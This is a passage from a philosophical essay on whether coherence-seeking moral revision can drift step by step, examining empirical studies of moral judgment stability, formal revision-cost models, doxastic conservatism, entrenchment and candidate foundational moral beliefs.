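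Holyoak and Simon traced this influence through six links. Smith's history affected what students thought of his motive, which affected their verdict, and so on through the newspaper comparison to the second dispute. They estimated the strength of a chain by multiplying the strengths of its links. The first two were 0.75 and 0.46, so Smith's history had an influence of about 0.35 on the first verdict. Over all six links the influence was 0.04, which means that a change of one standard deviation at the start moved the last belief by only a twenty-fifth of a standard deviation. They assumed the direction of the links in advance, but this model fitted the data much better than the alternatives they tried, in which Smith's history simply made everything he said less believable.

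This fading can limit how far a change in one belief spreads. Ruth's chain didn't fade, because she accepted each claim outright before she considered the next. If accepting the claim about bystanders had made her only somewhat more inclined to help a distant child, and that had made her only somewhat more inclined to go on giving, her view about the bystanders would have had almost no effect on whether she gave up her last luxuries. A long chain needs either a new reason at each step or a reasoner who turns a slight inclination into a firm belief. The students did something like the second when they gave a verdict and ended up highly confident about an evenly balanced case.

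In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities the same moral scenarios, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, even though philosophers know the standard cases and have thought about how they differ. The philosophers then said whether they accepted certain general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. Their answers depended substantially on which cases they had seen first.

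The result about principles seems to reflect the philosophers' efforts to be coherent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge may be reluctant to approve of diverting the trolley, because she would then have to say why she treated the two cases differently. If she considers diverting the trolley first, she approves of it and still finds the push repellent. The doctrine of double effect would explain her two different verdicts. Each philosopher could have reached a principle that fitted her verdicts, but the verdicts would still have depended on the order of the cases, which the experimenters chose at random.

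In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Philosophers usually recommend much more than a few minutes' reflection, and these studies can't show whether order still matters after years of it. They do show that people's judgments can depend on the order of cases even when they believe their opinion is settled.

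### Do small shifts build up unnoticed?

In four laboratory studies reported in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman asked participants to catch other people cheating. Participants were less likely to object when someone's behaviour got worse gradually than when it became equally bad all at once. Gino and Bazerman call this a slippery-slope effect and attribute at least part of it to people failing to notice the change.

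In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues found that standards can also become stricter. Participants judging a long series of coloured dots began to call purple dots blue when blue ones became rare. Similarly, as unethical requests to carry out research became less common, participants began to reject harmless requests that they would have accepted earlier. In the dot experiments, neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it.

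Both studies found gradual changes that people didn't notice, but neither gave participants a conflict between beliefs to resolve. The people judging research requests compared each request with the ones they had just seen, rather than deciding on reflection to adopt a broader idea of what is unethical. These results are closer to Ruth's year in the slaughterhouse than to her reasoning about the pond, so they are weak evidence that a search for coherence leads people astray. Her reasoning was still similar in that she judged each claim about giving from the position she had most recently reached. People who judge dots and cheating this way may well judge arguments this way too.

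People need to remember where their moral beliefs began to see how far they have moved, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people can lose track of this within minutes. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some statements were general principles, and others were about issues then in the Swedish news. Several were printed on a strip of paper on the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the strip stuck there, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning while the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed.

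The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. People corrected or later claimed to have noticed only 47 percent of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Hall and colleagues also had three raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations. By the raters' unanimous judgment, 53 percent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

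The participants were not simply indifferent. The reversals they accepted moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on a 9-point scale. People with more extreme views were more likely to notice a reversal, but even those who had chosen 1 or 9 accepted almost a third of the reversals of those answers. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the rest. Some participants may have spotted a change and been too polite to mention it, though the experimenters made corrections easy and counted a reversal as noticed even if someone said only at the end that something had felt wrong.

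The people in the park began by mistaking a false report of their opinion for a true one, not by revising a belief for the sake of coherence. Coherence may have played a part when they had to explain the view on the page, since they then looked for considerations to support it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used the same method with political opinions and found that the changes could last. So a person can acquire a new starting point by accident and then defend it with her own arguments.

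People also misremember their starting points without anyone tricking them. In their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked the students, about half an hour after their first ratings, to repeat those ratings as accurately as they could. Both groups remembered their first ratings as closer to their present view than they had been. Students who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −0.81 instead of −0.34, and those who had decided for Quest remembered 0.16 instead of −0.10. In the second experiment, which tested memory after two weeks, only Smith's supporters made this mistake, but just 18 students took that test.

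The agent in the computer model can't make this mistake, but a person judging her own faithfulness from memory would probably count too few lost beliefs. Ruth might honestly report that she had always had doubts about luxuries. To judge all her revisions together, she would do better to have written down what she believed at the start.

### Two weeks of moral judgments

Detecting drift in real people requires knowing how much moral judgments vary when nothing in particular prompts them to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Each dilemma involved sacrificing one person to save five, and participants rated on a 7-point scale whether someone should do it. The analysis covered 288 people for the first two rounds and 241 for the third.

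From the first week to the second, people changed their rating of a given dilemma about half the time. In 14 percent of cases they crossed the midpoint of the scale, switching between thinking that someone should take the proposed action and thinking that they shouldn't. More than half of the participants switched on at least one of the six dilemmas. The share who switched ranged from 8 percent on the surgeon's case to 20 percent on the least stable dilemma.

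Few of these changes seem to have resulted from reasoning. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone, and these participants accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change their ratings. Participants who had changed a rating in the second week were more likely than others to change it again in the third.

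A second change of belief could take someone further in the same direction, but anyone who crosses the midpoint twice ends up on the side where she started. The odds of crossing it in the third week were about five times as high for people who had crossed it in the second. Many of these reversals therefore cancelled out. Some may not have been changes of mind, because people paid a dollar to answer a survey don't always choose the same number twice.

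This instability would make drift hard to detect. If a researcher asked people about the trolley problem before and after an ethics course and found that one in seven had reversed their verdict, the course might still have had no effect. To find drift, she would have to compare them with people who hadn't taken the course, check whether the changes went in a consistent direction, and ask each person who changed their verdict why they did. Instability could also help start a chain of revisions. Someone who happens to approve of diverting the trolley on the day she first thinks about principles may build a theory around that verdict, and the theory could then keep her from reversing it.

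The longest follow-up in these experiments lasted about two weeks. Most of the experiments examined a single revision, and the lawsuit and the bonus dispute together involved two decisions within an hour. Ruth needed five revisions to get from the pond to giving away nearly everything, and each began from a view she had come to accept. To find out whether real people do this, researchers would have to wait after a first revision, confirm that the person still held the new view, and only then offer her the next argument.

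## Does giving revision a cost require foundational beliefs?

Ruth got from the pond to giving away nearly everything because each new claim made her beliefs a little more coherent and nothing counted against accepting it. She might have stopped earlier if changing her mind had carried a cost of its own. According to one argument, only foundational beliefs could supply that cost:

1. A pure coherence theory ranks whole systems of belief, not single beliefs.
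2. A system very different from Ruth's can be just as coherent as hers.
3. So coherence gives her no reason to keep her own system instead of the distant one.
4. So any reason to stay must come from beliefs that have some credibility apart from their fit with the rest, and those beliefs are foundational.

Step 1 is close to a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. In the example of the six claims about giving, Ruth scores a perfect 15 whether she accepts or rejects them all. Philosophers call this the multiple systems problem. Stainer (2018), in *Coherentism in Moral Epistemology*, hopes to ease it by giving beliefs about non-moral facts a larger role. That would rule out some systems, but someone who accepts all six claims and someone who rejects them all can agree about how many children are dying and what it costs to save one.

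Step 3 needs some care, because if two systems are equally coherent, Ruth has no reason to leave hers either. The problem arises when another system is slightly more coherent, since she then has a reason to switch and no reason to stay.

A coherentist can reply that coherence itself protects some beliefs. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, argues that when two beliefs conflict, a reasoner should keep the one that contributes more to the coherence of her whole set. She can then decide which belief to give up without assuming that any belief is credible on its own. But coherence protects a belief only while it fits with the others. At the start of the example, Ruth's belief about the pond adds nothing to her score because it doesn't fit with her other five verdicts, so Fanselow's rule would have her drop it. (In real life, many other beliefs about rescue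 would support it, but the example leaves them out.) Fanselow accepts that the method can overturn deeply held intuitions, and uses this to answer the charge that it is too conservative.

The remaining step, step 4, is false if Ruth can have a reason to stay that comes from neither coherence nor the credibility of particular beliefs.

### What different costs do to the chain

Ruth begins by accepting only b0, the claim that she must ruin her coat to save the child in the pond. Each further claim she accepts adds 1 point of coherence. As before, b0 has a weight of 6, which keeps her from dropping it. The table shows the cost of each step under three rules.

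| Next claim to accept | Gain in coherence | Cost counted from the latest position | Cost counted from the start | Extra weight on rejecting b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 (bystanders) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| b2 (a distant child) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| b3 (going on giving) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| b4 (other luxuries) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| b5 (giving until as badly off) | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

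If each step has a cost of 0.25, measured from the position she reached most recently, she still ends up accepting b5, because each step also gains her 1 point. As in the computer models, a fixed cost per step stops her either at once or not at all, and here the threshold is 1 point.

When Ruth counts her changes from the start, as the agent in the original computer model does, the total cost is 0.25 times the square of the number of beliefs she has changed. Two changes cost 1 point and three would cost 2.25. The third change would therefore add 1.25 to the cost for a gain of 1, so she stops after accepting b1 and b2. Accepting the last three claims in one leap would be worse, since it would add 5.25 to the cost for a gain of 3. This rule gives no privilege to any of the five verdicts she might revise.

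In the last column, only Ruth's rejection of b3 has extra weight, set at 1.5. She again stops after two changes if she considers the claims one at a time. But she can go further by accepting b3, b4 and b5 together, which gains 3 points and loses 1.5. A weight above 3 would prevent this too. She would then also keep rejecting b4 and b5, though neither rejection has extra weight, because accepting them while rejecting b3 would make her beliefs less coherent.

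So a cost can stop Ruth without giving special standing to any of the verdicts along the way. But she needs the weight on b0 to keep her belief about the pond. If we remove that weight and keep the squared cost, dropping b0 gains her 5 points at a cost of 0.25, so she gives up the belief and takes the short route to perfect coherence. A rule that treats all her beliefs alike will preserve most of them, but it may not preserve the one she was surest of.

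These numbers don't give Ruth a reason to count her changes from the start, or to count them at all. Philosophers have proposed several such reasons that don't involve foundational beliefs.

### Keeping what you already believe

The most direct proposal is that people should keep the beliefs they have unless something tells against them. Philosophers call this epistemic or doxastic conservatism, and it has nothing to do with politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes three versions:

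- Lawrence Sklar held that a person may keep a belief after discovering a rival that is equally well supported.
- Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), held that a person is justified in continuing to accept something "in the absence of a special reason not to".
- Roderick Chisholm held that the mere fact that someone believes something creates a presumption in its favour, as long as her other beliefs don't contradict it.

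Sklar's version answers the argument as stated, since it lets Ruth keep her beliefs when a distant system is only as coherent as her own. But it never applies in the chain, because each new position is slightly more coherent than the last.

Harman pointed out that most people can't say where they learned most of what they believe, and that they would have very few beliefs left if they had to drop every one whose evidence they had lost. He also thought that people who have to revise their beliefs should change as little as possible. According to Richard Feldman's 1989 review of Harman's book, Harman measured the size of a change by counting the explicit beliefs a person adds and the old ones she drops.

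Harman's conservatism gives revision a cost without requiring foundational beliefs. But it protects the beliefs a person holds now. Once Ruth has accepted b2, she has a conservative reason to keep it, just as she previously had one to keep the opposite belief. Each revision has a small cost, and reversing it would have another. Conservatism of this kind can make drift harder to undo while doing little to prevent it.

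Chisholm's version gives each belief a small weight of its own, and critics think this makes justification too easy to get. A person with equal evidence for two rival claims ought to suspend judgment, but on Chisholm's principle she could apparently become justified in believing either one just by believing it. David Christensen gives the example of someone who flips a coin, doesn't look at it, and decides to believe that it landed tails up. Ted Poston, who defends the principle, replies that believing something adds support only when a person has no evidence either way. But that seems to let her say "this is true, but I have no evidence for it", which sounds absurd.

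Roger White raises a different worry, about people who want to hold on to their beliefs to avoid error. From Ruth's current point of view, changing her mind would mean coming to believe something false. She might therefore conclude that she should avoid hearing arguments against her views. This would prevent drift, but White doubts that anyone wants to recommend it.

Some of the usual arguments for conservatism are also purely practical. Rethinking beliefs takes time and effort, which are limited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that saving time and effort doesn't make the beliefs people keep any better justified. Ruth could be too busy to think about b3 and still have no reason to think it false.

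### Ranking beliefs by how hard they are to give up

Logicians have built conservatism into formal theories of belief revision. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed the best-known one in the 1980s. Gärdenfors explained it using a ranking of beliefs by their "epistemic entrenchment". A reasoner who has to give something up is supposed to give up what is less entrenched.

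*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) sets out the rules that such a ranking must follow. If one belief entails another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because a reasoner who gives up the second must also give up the first. Only logical truths can have the highest rank, so even a highly entrenched moral belief is open to revision, unlike a strong foundation.

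The extra weight on rejecting b3 works roughly like entrenchment, and it need not come from independent credibility. Doyle mentions several things that might entrench a belief, such as how long someone has held it, how specific it is, how likely it is to be true, and the authority of its source. Only some of these are signs of truth. The ranking shows which beliefs Ruth would keep but doesn't justify keeping them.

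A fixed ranking of beliefs also can't express every kind of cost. Doyle points out that it can't express the aim of changing as few beliefs as possible. In Ruth's chain, when she counts her changes from the start, she keeps her rejection of b3 only because she has already changed two other beliefs. If, like most people, she had accepted b1 all along, her first two changes would be to accept b2 and b3, and she would stop before b4. So whether she keeps her rejection of b3 depends on how much else she has changed, not on a fixed rank. With an extra weight of 1.5 on rejecting b3, by contrast, she would refuse b3 from either starting point if she took one claim at a time.

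Even changing as little as possible is harder to define than it looks. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott considers reasoners who believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose Ruth is one of them, and she comes to accept that she must pay to save a distant child, which she used to deny. She could keep her belief that promises are binding, or she could drop that belief too, for no reason. Dropping it seems to be an obviously bigger change, but if she keeps it, she gains a belief she otherwise wouldn't, that she must pay to save the child and promises are binding.

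Each option therefore changes something that the other leaves alone. Rott proves that the same is true of any two different ways of accepting something one used to deny. He also shows that, under the standard theories, one sometimes gives up the more entrenched of two beliefs and keeps the less entrenched one because it follows from other beliefs one still holds.

The computer models and Ruth's example avoid the problem about promises by counting the beliefs on a short list. But the result then depends on what counts as one belief, and someone must decide that before a rule can treat every belief alike. Suppose Ruth's rejection of b3 were listed as four beliefs, about coats, shoes, hats and ties. Giving up all four after two earlier changes would bring her total to six, and the added cost would be 8 points instead of 1.25.

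### Trusting your own judgment

Ruth's beliefs about herself might also give her a reason to keep her current moral beliefs. Christensen asks why it is reasonable to keep believing that India has more people than the United States after forgetting where you learned it, but unreasonable to believe that the unseen coin landed tails up. He answers that other beliefs support the one about India. You think you got it from a reliable source, and nobody has contradicted you when the subject came up. Feldman makes a similar point about his belief in 1989 that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York. He had forgotten how he learned it, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians.

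Coherentists in ethics, such as David Brink and Folke Tersman, can use this idea to explain why considered judgments deserve some trust. Suppose Ruth believes that people usually judge well when they are informed and calm and have no personal stake, and that she met these conditions when she rejected b3. Those beliefs support her verdict, and nothing in the explanation is foundational.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe a reasoner, Oona, for whom a belief of this kind makes a difference. Oona thinks that hard work deserves a reward, but this conflicts with her view that everything we do is determined and that this rules out moral responsibility. She also believes that calm reflection tends to lead people towards moral truth, while the truths of metaphysics lie beyond human reason. She is therefore more willing to revise her view of free will than her view about hard work.

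A belief in one's own reliability might produce a cost that rises with each change, like the cost counted from the start. One reversal hardly shows that Ruth is a poor judge, but reversing five verdicts out of six should worry her. This cost is a loss of coherence with her beliefs about herself, not strictly a revision cost, so it challenges the claim that a distant system could be just as coherent as her own.

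But Ruth can revise her beliefs about herself too. Suppose her trust in her earlier judgment is worth 2 points of coherence. After accepting b2, she could give up that trust together with her last three verdicts, gaining 3 points and losing 2. She might tell herself that she had never been impartial about clothes. Trust in reflection could even make her revise her verdicts faster, because she accepted b1 and b2 after careful thought, whereas some of her original verdicts may have been little more than habit.

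### Staying on the subject

Baumberger and Brun give a reason for looking back to one's starting beliefs that doesn't depend on how reliable Ruth was. Suppose a theory implied that unrestricted egoism, racist discrimination and hurting people for fun were all right. They think we would conclude that it wasn't a moral theory, rather than change our moral beliefs to match. A reasoner's early commitments contain her best understanding of the subject. If she discards them without being able to explain why, she may no longer be answering the question she asked.

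This ties Ruth to her past without protecting any particular belief, and Baumberger and Brun reject any fixed limit on how many beliefs she may change. They say the beliefs she has to answer to include her initial commitments and any she later acquires from sources such as observation or testimony, but not those she adopted only because she inferred them from the theory she was building. If she accepted b1 and b2 purely to fit a theory, she can't treat them as a new starting point.

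But this demand is weak. Someone who thinks we must give until we are as badly off as the people we help is still talking about morality, so Ruth could move to b5 without changing the subject. The demand would stop her only when her beliefs were close to no longer being about morality. Even then, Baumberger and Brun allow that someone who can't reach an equilibrium may reasonably decide to ask a different question.

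### Choosing in advance where to stop

Scott Alexander, the blogger who would rather keep Carlsmith's utopia, suggests another kind of limit in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). He imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that immediately turned him into a murderer, but a 1 percent change seems harmless, and he could give the money to charity.

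Suppose Gandhi is willing to become 5 percent less reluctant to kill, but no more. After five pills, he cares slightly less about pacifism, so he is now willing to lose another 5 percent. He keeps taking pills until he is killing everyone in sight. Alexander thinks Gandhi should set a limit of five pills before he takes the first. To hold himself to it, he could have a friend keep the things he treasures most, with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. Its exact position may be arbitrary, but it works because people treat it as special.

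Ruth has the same problem if she ever restarts her count. With the squared cost, she stops at b2. If she later takes b2 as her starting point, she makes two more changes, accepting b3 and b4. After one more restart, she accepts b5. She would stay at b2 if she firmly committed to never restarting the count.

Gandhi can set a fence at 95 percent of his original pacifism without believing that this is the morally correct amount, so a fence isn't a foundational belief. But the pills change how much he cares about violence, while an argument for b3 gives Ruth a reason to think b3 is true. Her promise might stop her from giving the money away, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. She may also come to think she put the fence in the wrong place, because she chose it before hearing the argument. A fence makes most sense for someone who already has reason to distrust the arguments she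 is about to hear.

### Is a tie to the past already a foundation?

Foundationalists can reply that anyone who accepts all of this has conceded their point. A foundational belief needs only some justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. If Ruth's believing something counts in its favour, whatever else she believes, then her belief is foundational, though its justification may be very weak.

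This reply works well against Chisholm's version of conservatism. Chisholm would have agreed, since he used the principle to defend foundationalism. Doyle shows how to apply the same idea to a type of computer program that Harman and Gärdenfors regarded as a prime example of the foundations approach, one that records the reasons for each belief. The programmer can give every belief an extra reason that holds unless something directly challenges it. The program then keeps its beliefs by default, as Harman recommends, but each has a small foundation.

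But coherentists also rely on conservatism. A contributor to *Reason and Explanation*, Syndicate's symposium on Poston's book defending a coherence theory, writes that "Coherentism works only if conservatism works." Philosophers also classify reflective equilibrium differently. According to Baumberger and Brun, Elgin counts it as weak foundationalism. Freivogel cites Tersman for a purely coherentist reading, and Knight calls it a balance of coherentism and a foundationalism that allows for error.

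The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Rawls's fixed points have "no special foundations", because they remain open to revision and people don't hold them independently of their other beliefs. The claim depends on the second reason, since modest and weak foundations are open to revision too. The encyclopedia itself mentions philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, who treat moral intuitions as foundational but defeasible.

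Part of this dispute is about words. If every belief has the same slight credibility because the reasoner holds it, we can call all of her beliefs foundational or none of them, and her revisions will lead to the same beliefs either way.

The cost counted from the start, by contrast, doesn't assign credibility to individual beliefs. The cost of Ruth's third change depends on the two changes she has already made, so it doesn't measure how credible her rejection of b3 is. Baumberger and Brun draw a similar distinction. They require a reasoner to respect the commitments she has acquired and, separately, require some of her resulting beliefs to have independent credibility. She can respect an early belief by explaining why she gave it up, even if it no longer has any credibility. And a belief she acquired last week from good testimony can have independent credibility although it wasn't among her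 initial commitments. The foundationalist's reply fails in this respect, because tying a reasoner to her past beliefs as a whole needn't give any single belief a foundation.

But someone who defends the tie still has to explain why Ruth, having accepted b2, should care what she thought ten years ago. Formal theories can keep track of the past. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, looks for a conservative theory of belief change that takes the history of earlier changes into account. That doesn't explain why Ruth's history should count against a better-fitting belief. She could say that her early judgments were probably reliable, but then the foundationalist will ask whether they have credibility of their own. If she says that their reliability is only something else she believes, she can revise that belief too. A coherentist may answer that if nothing more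 can be said for her old judgments, she shouldn't hold on to them.

So step 4 is too strong, because revision can have a cost without foundational beliefs. The foundationalist can still argue more narrowly that unless some of Ruth's early verdicts have credibility independent of her other beliefs, she has no good epistemic reason to stop at b2, even if she has a practical one. None of the alternatives clearly gives her such an epistemic reason.

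It also matters in practice whether Ruth is tied equally to all her starting beliefs or whether particular beliefs have special standing. Suppose her friend Tom has always accepted all six claims. If each person should stay close to where they began, Ruth has a reason to resist b3 and Tom has a reason to keep it, even if they have heard the same arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for Sklar's conservatism, under which two people can hold the same belief on the same grounds, yet only one is justified because the other used to believe a rival. This won't trouble philosophers who think the same evidence can support more than one view.

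Suppose instead that the rejection of b3 has some credibility that doesn't depend on who believes it. Ruth then has a reason to keep rejecting b3, and Tom has a reason to reconsider a claim he has never doubted.

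## Would foundational beliefs stop the drift?

If some moral beliefs have credibility of their own, whether they would have stopped Ruth's drift depends on which beliefs they are. Philosophers have proposed candidates ranging from abstract axioms to verdicts about particular cases, and some are much more secure than others.

### Principles that need no proof

Intuitionists hold that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the intuitionist Henry Sidgwick looked for moral axioms. An axiom had to be clear and precise, seem self-evident on careful reflection, fit with the other axioms, and win the agreement of other competent judges. He thought most everyday moral rules failed these tests and the principles that passed were very abstract. One is that the good of any one person matters no more, from the point of view of the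 universe, than the good of any other.

W. D. Ross proposed a longer and more familiar list in 1930. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* gives its seven duties: keeping promises, making up for wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. Each holds pro tanto, meaning it always counts but other duties can outweigh it. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house but could do slightly more good by spending the day elsewhere. Ross thought the promise could still outweigh the extra good, while someone who cares only about results has to say you should break it.

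On Robert Audi's definition, the standard modern one, a claim is self-evident if it is true and an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it. Such a claim needn't be obvious. Audi's example is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which most people need a moment to see. Some obvious claims also aren't self-evident. It is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, but someone who knew nothing about the effects of smoking could fully understand that claim without being justified in believing it.

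Audi counts only truths as self-evident, so a belief in a self-evident claim can't be false, but people can still be mistaken about which claims are self-evident. Stratton-Lake, in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, also points out that on Audi's account, understanding a self-evident claim justifies believing it but doesn't compel belief. Ruth could therefore understand a self-evident principle and still let someone talk her out of it.

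It is also unclear how understanding Ross's claims about duty could be enough to justify believing them, since they don't look true by definition, as the claim about grandmothers does. According to Bedke, most recent intuitionists avoid relying on self-evidence. Many appeal instead to how things seem. A moral claim can seem true when we think about it, much as a stick in water seems bent, and both appearances can mislead.

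### The judgments a reasoner is surest of

Foundations can also be more specific. McMahan, in *Moral Intuition*, considers someone who distrusts her views about abortion, perhaps because they come from a religious education she has since rejected. She can start from related beliefs she is more confident of, such as beliefs about killing. Beliefs like these would be modest or weak foundations.

Philosophers dispute whether reflective equilibrium needs foundational beliefs. Ebertz (1993), in *Is Reflective Equilibrium a Coherentist Model?*, concluded that discussion of the method had not produced a coherentist account of justification. Cristian Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Justification without Intuitions*, defended the coherentist reading and, like Brink and Tersman, supported considered judgments with beliefs about how reliable those judgments are.

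Andreazza (2015), in *Equilíbrio reflexivo amplo e a revisibilidade das crenças morais*, treats Rawls's "provisional fixed points" as moderate foundations. A reasoner starts from the convictions she feels certain of, for example that slavery is unjust and that setting fire to a cat for fun is wrong. She looks for general ideas that explain them, as Rawls explained his convictions about slavery and religious toleration by the idea that citizens are free and equal. She then revises her less certain beliefs to agree with those ideas. This gives her a way to choose which beliefs to give up. Haslett had complained that coherence alone doesn't determine that choice.

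Andreazza expects the fixed points to survive a change of country, religion, class or politics, while other moral beliefs probably won't. But the method uses the fixed points to revise all the other beliefs. Ruth used her belief about the pond this way, and she kept it while reversing her other five verdicts.

### Truths that mark out the subject

*The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2014) defends a kind of fixed point quite different from Rawls's. These fixed points are supposed to be conceptual truths, true because of the concepts that make them up. Examples include the claims that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you, that it is wrong to humiliate people simply for pleasure, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. The claims apply to beings like us in a world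 like ours, and the wrongness they describe is pro tanto.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau look for several signs that a proposition is a conceptual truth. It is necessarily true if true, it helps to fix what the subject is, people can know it just by understanding it, and denying it bewilders anyone who has grasped the concepts. They think someone who rejects one of the fixed points is to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and that someone who rejects a large number isn't really thinking about morality. They leave open whether the fixed points are the basis of morality or only its boundary.

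Their view implies that error theorists, who think that no moral claim of this kind is true, don't fully understand moral concepts. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, deny this. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, doubts that any moral claim with real content is a conceptual truth. These doubts seem reasonable, because someone can spend a career studying the concept of wrongness and conclude that nothing is wrong. If that conclusion is a mistake, it seems more like a mistake about the world than a failure to understand the word "wrong".

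If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, the fixed points would rule out some large changes. One fixed point is that it is wrong to impose severe burdens on people simply because of how they look, so on their view nobody could reason her way to denying this without becoming confused about morality. But Ruth can accept all their examples of fixed points and still accept b5, the claim that she must give until she is as badly off as the people she helps. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also don't try to explain why anyone should care about morality instead of some rival system without the fixed points. A reasoner whose revisions conflicted with a fixed point could decide to adopt such a system.

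### Certainties and the riverbed

In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed things that people don't ordinarily doubt or defend, such as that they have hands. Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, extends the idea to morality. If someone suddenly remarked that it's wrong to kill people, you would wonder why he was telling you. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes killing wrong, for example by saying that it disables the victim completely and permanently. When Pleasants reads these explanations aloud, audiences tend to laugh. He concludes that the wrongness of killing an innocent, unthreatening person without special justification or excuse is too basic to defend or doubt.

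This is an odd kind of foundation, because Pleasants thinks that a basic certainty can't be justified. It would stop Ruth from drifting because she couldn't seriously doubt it, not because she had a good reason to keep it.

Deininger and Grimm, in *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning*, think that people can doubt the moral certainty Pleasants proposes about killing. They point to Austria's debate about assisted suicide, in which each side could understand the other's reasons. Pleasants can answer that his certainty allows exceptions. Deininger and Grimm reply that as long as people can argue about which killings are wrong and who counts as innocent, they haven't reached anything beyond doubt. They think only rules without moral content have that status, such as the rule that we should treat equals equally. In Ernst Tugendhat's example, which they use, a parent cutting a birthday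 cake gives every child the same size of slice unless there is a reason not to. A child who says she should have more because it is her birthday accepts the rule but argues that she and the other children aren't equal in this case.

Wittgenstein himself allowed that certainties can change. Eriksen (2020) explains in *Winds of Change* that Wittgenstein compared them to a riverbed that channels the water above it. Fluid beliefs can harden into part of the bed, and hard ones can become fluid again. The bank is partly sand, which washes away in one place and settles in another, and partly hard rock, "subject to no alteration or only to an imperceptible one".

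The certainties that were supposed to limit drift could shift too. That shift wouldn't count as drift, because it can happen without anyone deciding to revise a belief. If it is slow enough, each generation might think that people had always held the certainties it inherited.

Wittgenstein also wrote that what stands fast is "held fast by what lies around it" (quoted in TheCollector's *Wittgenstein on Certainty*) and that his foundation walls were "carried by the whole house" (quoted in Grayling's *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty*). These remarks suggest that certainties get their security from the beliefs and practices around them. If so, certainties resemble a coherentist's most entrenched beliefs, and could lose that security as the surrounding beliefs and practices changed.

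### How beliefs can drift around a foundation

Even a belief that is never revised protects only the beliefs connected with it, and it may not protect all of those. Suppose Ruth's rejection of b5 were infallible. She would still accept b1, b2, b3 and b4, one at a time, and stop with 14 points out of 15. Her foundational belief would prevent only the last step, after she had reversed four verdicts. To keep her near where she began, the foundational belief would have to be her rejection of b1 or b2, the claims about bystanders and the distant child, and few philosophers would call either rejection self-evident.

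Ross's duties also allow Ruth's beliefs to drift. Without denying that any of the seven duties matters, she can go from the pond to giving away nearly everything by giving more weight to helping strangers compared with everything else she cares about. Ross thought people have to use judgment to settle conflicts between duties, and that their conclusions about what to do all things considered aren't self-evident. All six of Ruth's claims are such conclusions.

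But Ross's list blocks one route to utilitarianism. Someone who moves towards it for the sake of simplicity has to conclude that promises and gratitude matter only because of the welfare they produce. If it is self-evident that they also matter in themselves, she has a reason to reject that conclusion, however simple the theory is. Several independent foundations can limit how far a reasoner simplifies her beliefs, even if they don't settle how she should weigh those foundations against each other.

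People can also change how they apply a principle without changing its wording. Pleasants follows historians who think that the basic moral rules have hardly changed since ancient times, though beliefs about whom they cover have changed a great deal. People in slave-owning societies could see that slaves suffered badly and still regard slavery as natural. In Nazi Germany, he argues, people remained certain that killing is wrong but stopped applying that certainty to whole groups whom they came to see as threatening and as less than persons. Propaganda and fear caused much of this change, so it isn't a clear case of revising beliefs for coherence. But it shows that a principle may rule out very little if people can change whom it covers. Pleasants needs these exceptions to defend his claim that the certainty is universal, but each one he allows makes the certainty less able to prevent drift.

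The rule about treating equals equally is the extreme case. It is the most secure of the proposed foundations and may be beyond doubt, but it doesn't specify who is equal to whom. It also gives Ruth her reason to move down the chain, since she earns her points by treating neighbouring claims alike.

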